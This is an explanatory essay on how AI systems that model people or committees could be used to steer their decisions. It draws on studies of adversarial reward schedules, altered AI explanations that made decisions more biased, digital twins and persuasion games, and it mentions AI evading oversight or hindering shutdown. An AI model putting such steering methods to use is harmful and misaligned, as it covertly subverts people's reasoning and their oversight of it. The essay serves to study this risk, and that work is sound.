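# Manipulation risks when AI systems model human deliberators

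## What the concern is and the terms it needs

An AI system that can predict how a person will reason towards a judgement could also help someone shape that judgement, and the same may be true for a group deciding together. Andrew Critch and David Krueger raised the possibility for groups in one sentence of their long research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They were thinking of committees that might instruct or oversee powerful AI systems, but the worry applies equally to a company board, a jury or a panel of judges.

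Suppose an AI assistant drafts board papers for a company with nine directors. From three years of minutes, transcripts and marked-up drafts, it has learned that the finance director turns against any proposal that leaves cash flow to the appendix, and that the chair will not overrule a unanimous management team. It has also learned that two newer members wait to hear what a former regulator on the board thinks, and then agree with her. Management now wants approval for an acquisition and asks the assistant for a paper that will get it. The assistant writes a draft that opens with cash flow and mentions early on that the managers are unanimous. It also suggests that someone telephone the former regulator before the meeting. The draft contains no false statements. The board approves the deal, and no director knows that the paper read so well because it was tailored to them.

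The case is imaginary, though parts of it exist. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support its boardroom work. According to the head of Diligent, a maker of board software, some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult discussions. Such a replica is a digital twin if it is a language model set up with one real person's data to answer as that person would. OnBoard (2026), a vendor with more than 7,000 client organisations, advertises software that tailors briefings to each director's expertise and remembers every decision the board has made. A record of expertise is much less than a model of how a director weighs an argument, but the material for such a model is accumulating, often without rules. In OnBoard's own survey, 92% of directors had used AI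 for board work in the previous six months, and 63% sat on boards with no formal AI policy.

Some directors are already wary. For *Inside the quirky new ways boards are using AI*, Hawkes (2026) interviewed Australian board advisers and executives who ask chatbots what Warren Buffett would want to know about a board paper, or to argue against a proposal. One of them, Matt Mueller, sits on four boards and will not let AI summarise the board papers because that "feels like handing over an element of a director's judgement".

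Deliberation is the weighing of reasons and evidence, alone or with others, before reaching a judgement or decision. A deliberator is a person or group that does this, and a committee is any small group that must reach a joint decision. A model of a deliberator is a program that predicts what a given person or committee will conclude, given what they see and hear. Steering means choosing what a deliberator sees or hears so as to bring about a particular judgement. The term covers any method or motive, so it applies both to a barrister who puts her witnesses in a good order and to a fraudster who slips the jury a forged letter.

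### The warning of 2020

Critch and Krueger describe twenty-nine directions for technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They include a short passage for each on side effects, the harm that could follow if people applied the research carelessly or for bad ends. The concern about modeling human deliberators comes from three of these passages.

Direction 7 deals with systems that infer what people believe. A medical intern who sees a doctor prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient should infer that the doctor has not heard about the allergy, and an AI assistant would need the same skill. The risk is that anyone with a detailed enough model of a person can also start from a belief they want the person to hold and work out what that person "would need to see or hear" to be convinced of it.

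In Direction 8, Critch and Krueger turn to attention, memory and the rest of human cognition. Their example is an assistant whose boss has replied to a long email from a prospective client without reading the question in its last line. The assistant guesses what happened and directs her back to the question. A sender who wanted her to miss it could use the same knowledge of her habits to decide where to put it. Critch and Krueger call both directions "dual use", a term for research that can serve both helpful and harmful ends. They add that models of this kind can already be used to manipulate people, as when social media platforms create addictive features using user models, which hold what a system has stored or inferred about each user.

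Their notation shows how close the two uses are. They write *B* for the mapping from a person's preferences *p* to the person's behaviour *b*, so that *B*(*p*) = *b*. A designer who wants a system to serve someone observes *b* and solves for *p*. If behaviour also depends on *x*, the material in front of the person, the mapping becomes *B*(*p*, *x*) = *b*, and someone who wants a particular *b* can take *p* as known and solve for *x*. Both need *B*, so improving the estimate of *B* for the first purpose also improves it for the second.

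Direction 22 extends this to committees. A committee's instructions to an AI system will leave much unsaid, and the system could fill the gaps by estimating what the members would have settled on in a much longer meeting. This requires a model of how their opinions change as they talk, which Critch and Krueger propose to obtain by fitting a model of interacting agents to the members' observed behaviour. They warn that, just as modelling single humans could make it easier to manipulate them, modelling a committee's deliberation may make it easier to manipulate the committee's judgements, "intentionally or unintentionally". They ask for judicious use and then move on to the next direction.

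The stakes are highest when the committee oversees the AI system that models it. Critch and Krueger imagine a member who suspects that an AI system should be shut down but hesitates to propose it because the system might learn of the proposal and make shutdown harder. For this reason, they separately call for deliberation in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists evading human oversight as a possible use of manipulation by AI systems.

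Critch and Krueger offer a short warning. They ran no experiment on committees, and they ask readers to treat the side effects described throughout the agenda as possibilities rather than forecasts. They extend the concern from one person to several by analogy, which could overstate or understate the risk. A group may be harder to steer than any one of its members, because members can catch what a lone reader would miss. But one member can reverse a five-to-four vote, so someone who knows which member holds the deciding vote needs to persuade only that person.

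### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Much steering is harmless or welcome. If the acquisition depends on cash, the assistant should put cash on the first page, whatever the finance director's habits. Anyone who objects to the board paper therefore has to say what was wrong with how it steered its readers.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Under its definitions, rational persuasion has transparent goals and works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It leaves the person room to reflect, and succeeds only if the evidence stands up to that reflection. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *Protecting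 people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference with two AI models that give health advice. One provides the facts for a well-informed decision, while the other uses fear to push the person into an ill-informed and harmful one.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, which manipulation always involves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against the person's interests. A director who sees through a misleading chart has suffered process harm but not outcome harm.

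Other writers put more weight on concealment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, identifies the critical feature as a hidden aim, one that users never agreed to and would not think to look for. It also treats manipulation as especially troubling when combined with personalisation, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. But some manipulation is open. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are hard to overlook. Philosophers have variously explained manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and some doubt that any definition will cover every case. A workable definition for AI systems and deliberators is that manipulation is steering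 that works by exploiting weaknesses or hiding its purpose, not by giving good reasons. Rational persuasion is then changing someone's mind openly, with relevant facts and sound reasons.

Such a definition is harder to apply to a machine, particularly one that nobody designed to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics of manipulation in earlier work and finds difficulties with each: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

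A system has an incentive to influence people in a certain way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. If the developers of the board's assistant rewarded it for each paper that directors approved, it would have an incentive to influence them. It might still never act on that incentive, perhaps for lack of data or capacity. A system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent would exclude that case. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

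Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, because they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully accepts it and as coercion otherwise. People may be aware of only part of what a system is doing. The nine directors, for example, know that an assistant drafts their papers, but they may not know that it has learned from three years of their arguments or that management asked it to get their approval.

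Using harm as a mark of manipulation requires deciding which changes of mind are bad, and people will not agree about that on political questions. They disagree even about mild cases. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because opting out takes effort. One can call this a benefit or object that it bypasses people's own judgment. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that, by this definition, a program that puts mathematics exercises in the order from which pupils learn most would be manipulative.

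The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw even in a case with one speaker, one listener and one true fact. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, although the two statements carry the same information. Suppose a surgeon mentions survival because she thinks the patient should have the operation. She has given a relevant and accurate fact, as rational persuasion requires, but she has also exploited a known quirk of human judgement, as manipulators do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that having to phrase the fact one way or the other does not by itself excuse her choice. It compares her to a passenger on a packed underground train, who cannot help bumping into people but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

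Like the surgeon, anyone who drafts a board paper has to put something first on every page and leave out most of the available facts. The drafter faces these choices even without a model of the readers, but a model removes much of the guesswork about which choice will work on whom. That makes it harder to excuse slanted wording by saying that some slant was unavoidable.

### The three links in the argument

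For the board's assistant to pose the danger that Critch and Krueger describe, three separate things have to be true.

The model must accurately predict what these nine people will conclude about a new question after they have heard one another speak. A board that meets eight times a year leaves a short record to learn from, and the companies it considers buying differ from one another.

Prediction must also make it possible to steer the decision, which it does not always do. A program that has seen the finance director vote against six acquisitions may correctly forecast the seventh vote without helping anyone who wants to change it. A manipulator needs a model that correctly predicts how the vote would differ if the paper differed, including for papers that no one has written yet. Some version of the paper must also produce the desired result. A director who will refuse under every version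 is perfectly predictable but cannot be steered, at least by means of the paper.

Finally, someone must use the power, or it must affect the system's behaviour without anyone asking for it. Management might use it deliberately, as in the imaginary case, and so might a vendor or an intruder. An assistant whose training rewarded approval could also come to write papers that exploit the directors' habits without anyone intending it, while everyone involved believed it was just getting better at drafting.

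Evidence that a model tries to manipulate people can be mistaken for evidence that it succeeds. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative cues (its propensity) and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (its efficacy). In one condition they told the model to use such cues in pursuit of a covert goal, and in another they gave it the goal without that instruction. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A system that often tries to manipulate people may therefore be bad at it, and one that rarely tries may still be able to do it well.

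## Modelling one person and searching the model for what moves them

Using a model to steer one person takes two steps. The sender first fits the model to the person's past behaviour, so that it predicts what the person will conclude from a given input. The sender then tries many inputs on the model and keeps the one most likely to produce the wanted judgement. The person takes no part in the second step. For example, the board's assistant could test ten thousand openings for its paper overnight on a model of the finance director, who would read only the one it selected.

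Let *h* stand for the person's history, meaning whatever the record holds about their past judgements and what led up to them. Let *m* be a message from the set *M* of messages that the sender is able and willing to send, and let *y*\* be the judgement that the sender wants. The fitted model supplies P(*y*\* | *m*, *h*), an estimate of the probability that a person with history *h* will reach *y*\* after receiving *m*. The search then comes down to one line:

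choose *m* in *M* to maximise P(*y*\* | *m*, *h*).

A message here can be anything the sender controls, including the order of topics, a chart or the timing of a reward. The formula is the step that Critch and Krueger described, solving for the material, except that it uses a probability instead of a certain response. It does not separate good reasons from exploited weaknesses. A sender can exclude false papers from *M*, but the search still does not distinguish accurate papers that inform the finance director from accurate papers that exploit a habit.

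### What an imperfect model costs the sender

The sender knows only the model's estimates and not the true probabilities. Write *f*(*m*) for the true probability that the person reaches *y*\* after message *m*, and *g*(*m*) for the model's estimate of it. Suppose the two never differ by more than *e* for any message in *M*. Call the message that the search picks *a*, and the message that would really work best *b*. Then:

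- *f*(*a*) ≥ *g*(*a*) − *e*, because the model overstates *a* by at most *e*;
- *g*(*a*) ≥ *g*(*b*), because the search picked *a* over *b*;
- *g*(*b*) ≥ *f*(*b*) − *e*, because the model understates *b* by at most *e*.

Combining the three lines gives *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) − 2*e*, so the chosen message falls at most 2*e* short of the best one. If the model is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points, and the best possible draft would win the finance director's vote 80% of the time, the draft the search picks will win it at least 70% of the time.

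The sender often loses less than the maximum of 2*e*, which occurs only when the model overrates the chosen message by *e* and underrates the best one by *e*. An error that is the same for every message causes no loss, because a model that scores every draft 20 points too high still ranks them correctly.

However, the bound holds only if *e* is the largest error on any message searched, and published tests of such models mostly report an average. A low average error doesn't rule out a large error on the chosen message, because a search for the highest estimate tends to find messages that the model overrates. Suppose the assistant tries 1,000 drafts and none of them makes any difference, so that each would win the vote exactly half the time. Suppose also that the model's estimates follow a bell curve around 50%, independently of one another, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average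 error is then only 4 points, but the highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 66%, and the search will pick that draft. Management will expect a 66% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%. With 10,000 drafts, the highest estimate will typically be about 69%, while the true chance will still be 50%.

A wide search also reaches messages unlike any the model learned from, where its errors are likely to be larger. So enlarging *M* may add a message better than any already in it, but leave the sender unable to tell which message is best.

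### Shaping choices with equal rewards

An early demonstration of both steps on people used a simple task. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice are more effective tools for influencing people than the qualitative principles of psychology. Each participant chooses between two options on a screen 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The designer of the reward schedule wants the participant to favour one option, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option.

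Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a recurrent neural network to the published choices of 484 people on this task. The network predicted each person's next choice from a running summary of everything that had happened so far. The researchers then froze it and trained a second program, the adversary, to decide before every choice which options would be rewarded. The adversary earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. Its training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for human volunteers, so the method needs a model to simulate them.

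The researchers then tried the adversary on 157 new people. The fitted network tracked each person's choices as they made them, and the adversary used the network's running summary to place the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, although both options carried the same number of rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against simulated people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. The adversary would also be expected to do worse on real people if its search had partly exploited errors in the model.

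In simulated runs, the adversary assigned rewards to the target when the person was about to choose it, and to the other option when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Once someone had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often, saving rewards for later. If the person switched away, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to return to the target right after trying the other option and getting no reward, so the adversary placed the other option's rewards on exactly those turns, when they would go uncollected. Every reward was genuine, and an auditor who only counted the rewards on each side would have found nothing wrong.

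The fit to human behaviour mattered a great deal. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that raises or lowers its estimate of each option after every outcome. That adversary pushed the algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but pushed the network fitted to people there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data succeeded against Q-learning only 55.2% of the time. A sender with the wrong model of the reader therefore loses most of the advantage.

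Two further experiments varied the adversary's knowledge and aims. In one, people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could only reorder the symbols, and it had no information about the individual, including how they responded. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, a small increase over the 9.5 made with a random order.

The other experiment was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could pass some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount passed, and the partner decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted one model to 232 people and trained two artificial partners on that same model. The first aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at the start to gain trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. The second aimed to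 leave both sides with equal earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them.

Dezfouli and colleagues knew that an adversary can push the simulated person into situations the training data never covered, where the predictions become poor. They limited this problem, called extrapolation error, by using small networks of at most ten units. They also proposed testing the adversary's choices on people, refitting the model to the results and searching again. A sender who can repeat the exchange many times could therefore correct the model where the search had gone wrong.

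The competition's organisers recruited 3,521 participants and paired each with a single algorithm. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that schedules designed with quantitative models biased people's choices most successfully. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry that gave rewards on the target side in a regular sequence with lengthening gaps, and suspended the sequence when the participant chose the other side. A designer can therefore also start from a general human tendency, here a liking for patterns, without modelling the particular participant.

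These participants clicked on squares for a cent a time or passed small sums to a stranger, without weighing reasons. The results show that the two steps work on habits of learning and trust. A director reading about an acquisition has a more complicated task, because it involves weighing reasons.

### Rewriting the explanation of a recommendation

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), participants made yes-or-no judgements with help from an AI model, which gave a recommendation and an explanation. The four tasks were to decide whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. The explanation gave a score to each feature of the case, such as age or number of previous crimes, or to parts of the text. Each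 score showed how far that feature or part had pushed the recommendation up or down.

For the first step, Li and Yin collected the decisions of 272 people, who each judged 15 cases. They fitted a small neural network for each task to predict a person's final decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The networks predicted 74% of decisions correctly for income, 79% for reoffending, 65% for bias and 76% for toxicity. The networks used no information about the individual decision-maker, so *h* was empty in the notation above.

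In the second step, Li and Yin used gradient descent to search for an explanation. Starting from random scores, a computer calculated which small change to each score would make the wanted decision more likely according to the network, made those changes and repeated the process. The only constraint was that the scores had to add up in favour of the recommendation the AI model had actually given, and the search did not use the AI model's inner workings. The resulting explanation looked like an account of how the AI model had reached its recommendation, but the search had chosen it only for its effect on the reader.

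In the harmful version, the target decisions discriminated between groups. In the reoffending task, the target was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one. In the income task, it was high earnings for men and low earnings for women. Li and Yin measured unfairness by the gap between groups in false positives and the gap in false negatives. People who saw the altered explanations had a significantly larger gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks than people who saw ordinary ones, and a significantly larger gap in false negatives in the bias task. In the toxicity task, the gap in false positives also grew, but the evidence was weaker. Li and Yin did not find that every measure worsened in every task.

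In the bias task, the network predicted one decision in three incorrectly, yet the search still found explanations that made people's decisions less fair. A model that predicts people rather poorly can still correctly show which way a change in the message will push them.

Li and Yin then used the same networks to help people make better decisions. A separate method combined people's unaided judgement with the AI model's recommendation, and usually produced better decisions than either alone. Li and Yin set the target decision, *y*\*, to this method's output and searched again. The altered explanations significantly improved accuracy for income, reoffending and bias, but made no significant difference for toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The technique is dual use, since only *y*\* had to change.

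Participants did not seem to notice the alterations in either version. On average, they rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful, understandable or trustworthy than ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence than if they had tried and failed to spot altered explanations, because Li and Yin asked only for ratings and each person saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could compare the two. However, people who use such a system at work normally have nothing to compare either. The helpful version would also be open to criticism under a definition of manipulation based on hidden purposes, since those participants did not know that someone had chosen their explanations to influence them.

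### How a digital twin is made, and how well it answers

Both searches ran over short lists of numbers or symbols. Language models make it possible to apply the method to prose, such as a board paper, because one program can write candidate messages and another can simulate the reader.

The usual way to model one person is to make a digital twin. The builder gathers the person's answers to questions and puts them in the prompt of an existing language model, with an instruction to play that person. The model does not need to be retrained. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published twins differ mainly in the kind of data they use and in how builders give it to the model. Some builders use transcripts of two-hour interviews, and others use questionnaires. The best-known public collection of questionnaire data, Twin-2K-500, covers more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500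 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to well-known biases. Answering them took almost two and a half hours on average, and one person's answers fill about 128,000 characters.

People change some of their answers when asked again two weeks later, so researchers often divide a digital twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) recounts that early twins built from interviews and surveys scored 86% on this measure for a large American social survey. The first Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% after the same adjustment, but they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers checked.

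High scores of this kind can come from knowledge of people in general. To test that possibility, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies and put the same questions to each person's twin. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. To score accuracy, they divided the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

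| Information behind the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts about the person | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A language model given no information about the person was almost as accurate as the full twin, and the twin was not significantly more accurate than a model given only 14 facts, such as age, income and party. Nearly all of the twin's accuracy came from knowledge of how people usually answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of individual personality, likewise concludes that a low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured an individual.

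The twins do better on correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background, one of whom rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so the twins are no more accurate, but they rank the two people correctly. A sender who wants to know which of nine directors is most likely to object needs only the ranking. But the average correlation is weak, at about 0.2, so the sender would often pick the wrong director.

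Peng and colleagues found five ways in which twins distort the people they represent. The twins' answers varied less from person to person than the human answers did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model given no information about individuals than to those of the actual people. Twins also relied on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which describes many company directors. They expressed more trust in people and in technology than their human counterparts did.

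The last distortion, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality, bears directly on manipulation. Twins displayed knowledge that their humans lacked and gave the textbook answer more often. They failed to show the pull of a default option in a newly designed study but showed it strongly in a famous older one, probably because the language model's training data included the older result. A sender who searched such a twin for a person's weaknesses could miss real ones and find others that exist only in the psychology literature. The twin might be a better guide to which good reasons the person would accept.

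Changing the language model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1. Stronger models have appeared since, so this is not an upper limit. Better use of the data has already improved predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a person's earlier answers are relevant to each kind of question, and gives the model those answers instead of the whole transcript. With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, the method raised the share of exactly correct predictions on Twin-2K-500 from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

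### Predicting an answer and predicting a change of mind

All these tests measure how well a model predicts a person's answer, but a sender needs to know how that answer would change with the message. In the earlier notation, the first task is to estimate P(*y*\* | *m*, *h*) for a single *m*, and the second is to estimate the difference between P(*y*\* | *m*₁, *h*) and P(*y*\* | *m*₂, *h*). If the finance director has a 10% chance of approving after one draft and 13% after another, a model that estimates 12% for both is nearly right each time but doesn't help the sender choose between the drafts.

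Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how well language models simulate changes in people's views. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated each participant's responses to the same comments, using that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first answer.

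Given a person's actual first answer, five of the six models predicted the second without a significant lean in either direction. Their predictions were still off by between 0.64 and 0.82 points on average, and the sixth model's by 0.90. When the models had to predict the first answer from personal details, all six got the spread of opinions wrong, which made their predictions of the second answer wrong too. The first answer mattered much more than the demographic and personality data, and removing that data made no consistent difference.

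A sender can learn little from even the better results. People often kept their first view after reading the comments, and when they changed it, they tended to change it a lot. The models changed their answers more often, but by less. A program that repeated everyone's first answer would be exactly right about all the people who did not change their view, but it would contain no information about how to change anyone's.

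The rankings of the comments come closest to what a search requires. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the model's on a scale from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for reversed ones. The six models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. A sender who used one of them to pick the most convincing of three comments for a given person would have done about as well by choosing at random. Participants disagreed widely about which comments were good, but each model ranked much the same comments highest whichever person it was simulating. The test is indirect, because Pohl and colleagues leave open whether the models would be swayed more by the comments they rate as more convincing. The models also had much less information about each participant than a board's assistant could get from three years of minutes.

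*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found only slight agreement between eight models' reactions to real one-off attempts at persuasion and human reactions to the same arguments. Some models were harder to persuade than humans, and others were easier. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), models that were shown other people's opinions changed their answers more readily than humans did. A sender who tests a message on a model that is too easily persuaded will overestimate the message's effect on people.

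One response is to give the simulated person an explicit rule for changing their mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use equations from psychology and economics, including one by the economist David Grether. It starts from Bayes' rule, by which the odds of guilt after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Grether's version adds two exponents:

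odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

With both exponents at 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with α above 1 clings too firmly to their initial view. If a judge starts at even odds and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent, Bayes' rule gives an 80% probability of guilt. With β at 0.5, the odds rise only to two to one, or 67%. A sender who could estimate both exponents for a particular judge would have a description of how that judge changes their mind, which a record of past verdicts alone does not provide.

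Cheng and colleagues had language models play a court that followed such rules, in trials adapted from the records of the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, while a prosecutor sought a conviction. Large models could follow the equations from instructions alone, but small ones needed training. Small models that practised persuasion on courts with varied rules shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on courts that followed Bayes' rule. Because the targets were language models, the result concerns how to train a persuader and does not show that any real judge fits the equations.

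*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) takes a related approach, simulating a person with a network of connected beliefs that are updated by Bayes' rule during a conversation. One test paired dialogues that argued for and against the same proposition, and measured how much further the simulated person moved for one side than for the other. The gap was 0.077 with the network and 0.154 for a plain language model, but it rose to 0.236 when the network was only described in the prompt. The structured simulator was therefore more even-handed, though an even-handed simulator can still be inaccurate about a given person. Persuading real people in conversation differs because the persuader can also learn from each reply.

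### Testing messages before sending them

Companies and researchers already use simulated readers to choose between messages. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) favour this partly because a firm can try out wording without annoying its customers. One of their twelve industry cases concerned an engagement letter, the document that sets the terms between a business-service firm and its clients. Simulated clients compared two versions, one with revised liability terms and the other with revised liability and payment terms.

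When a GPT model received descriptions of the clients it was simulating, acceptance was 17.25 percentage points higher for the letter with both revisions. Without the descriptions, it was 15.50 points lower, and a firm relying on that simulation would have sent the other letter. The two set-ups also assembled their prompts differently, so Zhu and colleagues do not attribute the whole reversal to the missing descriptions. They present their findings as hypotheses to test on people. The case shows how a search can settle on a message because of an incidental choice in how the simulator was set up.

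Twins predict better when their data include the person's reactions to similar messages. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used ratings from 301 young smokers, who had each judged ten messages about quitting. Each smoker's twin received a personal profile and seven of that smoker's ratings, then predicted the other three. The twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question, compared with at most 39% for language models without the person's ratings. On a scale of negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

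The researchers then used the twins to select between 5 and 25 of the 124 messages. On average, real smokers rated the selected messages higher than a random selection, and less than half a point below their own top-rated messages. So a twin that gives the wrong rating half the time can still be useful for selecting messages. The board's assistant has comparable data in the directors' marked-up drafts, which record how each director reacted to earlier papers. However, Han and colleagues measured whether smokers thought a message would help, not whether anyone stopped smoking.

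A search on simulated readers can find text that also works on real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, trained a model to write product descriptions that a simulated audience would prefer. People then compared these descriptions with the untrained model's, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%, against 50% expected by chance) they said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy. The gain is modest, but the simulated audience had evidently captured something that real readers respond to. But *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which also trained persuaders on simulated readers, warns that the simulated responses may not fully reflect those of people.

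The largest improvement so far came from training the model on what readers did. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used an archive of experiments by the news site Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article at random and counted the clicks. From each pair of headlines with a clear winner, a language model had to pick the one that drew more clicks. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, was right 53.7% of the time when the researchers asked it without any training on clicks, barely better than guessing. After they trained it on the click records of earlier experiments, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model, reached 72.1% without such training.

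This is partly because the headlines people click on differ from the ones a plausible reader would say they prefer. The untrained model favoured headlines phrased as questions, but these drew fewer clicks. In one pair, both it and Opus 5.5 preferred "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Readers were more than four times as likely to click on the alternative, in which a woman says that a superhero has a mental illness and the writer agrees.

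Jung and An's model predicts how a crowd will respond and has no information about individual readers. When they used the reading histories of individual news users, the trained model did no better than one they had only prompted. Predictions of how long people would watch a video stayed close to chance. The success with headlines also depended on unusual data. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a difference in clicks could only come from the headline or from luck. Old board papers were not randomised in this way. If managers put cash flow on the first page only when a proposal is financially sound, then in a model fitted to past votes, the effect of sound finances may look like an effect of the first page.

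A director also reads only one version of each paper, so there is no record of how they would have responded to a different version. An assistant that drafted all the papers could vary them at random and learn from the votes, but eight meetings a year would give it very few comparisons. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people every day could vary the chatbot's replies and record what users do next. The company would then have the kind of data that made the headline model accurate, along with a history of each user.

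## Whether knowing a person's mind makes persuasion stronger

A persuader in conversation can ask what the other person knows and cares about and choose arguments to suit, or can skip the questions and simply argue well. If the second approach works as well as the first, then what the board's assistant has learned about the nine directors adds little to its power over them, and being able to predict people does little to help steer them.

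### A game won by revealing the right facts

Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour through beliefs and desires "theory of mind". They often test it by asking where a character in a story will look for a marble that someone has moved. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether language models can use this ability to change a decision.

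A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario these are AI policies, and each affects the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes. It prefers C based on those five facts, but would prefer B if it learned the other four. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds the other two.

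Suppose the target wants safe models, fast development and public trust. The persuader says that A will speed up development and that C will make models less safe, and the target switches from C to A. If the persuader then adds that B will speed up development and increase public trust, the target switches to B. The game does not allow false statements, so the persuader wins by choosing which truths to tell, as in the imaginary board paper.

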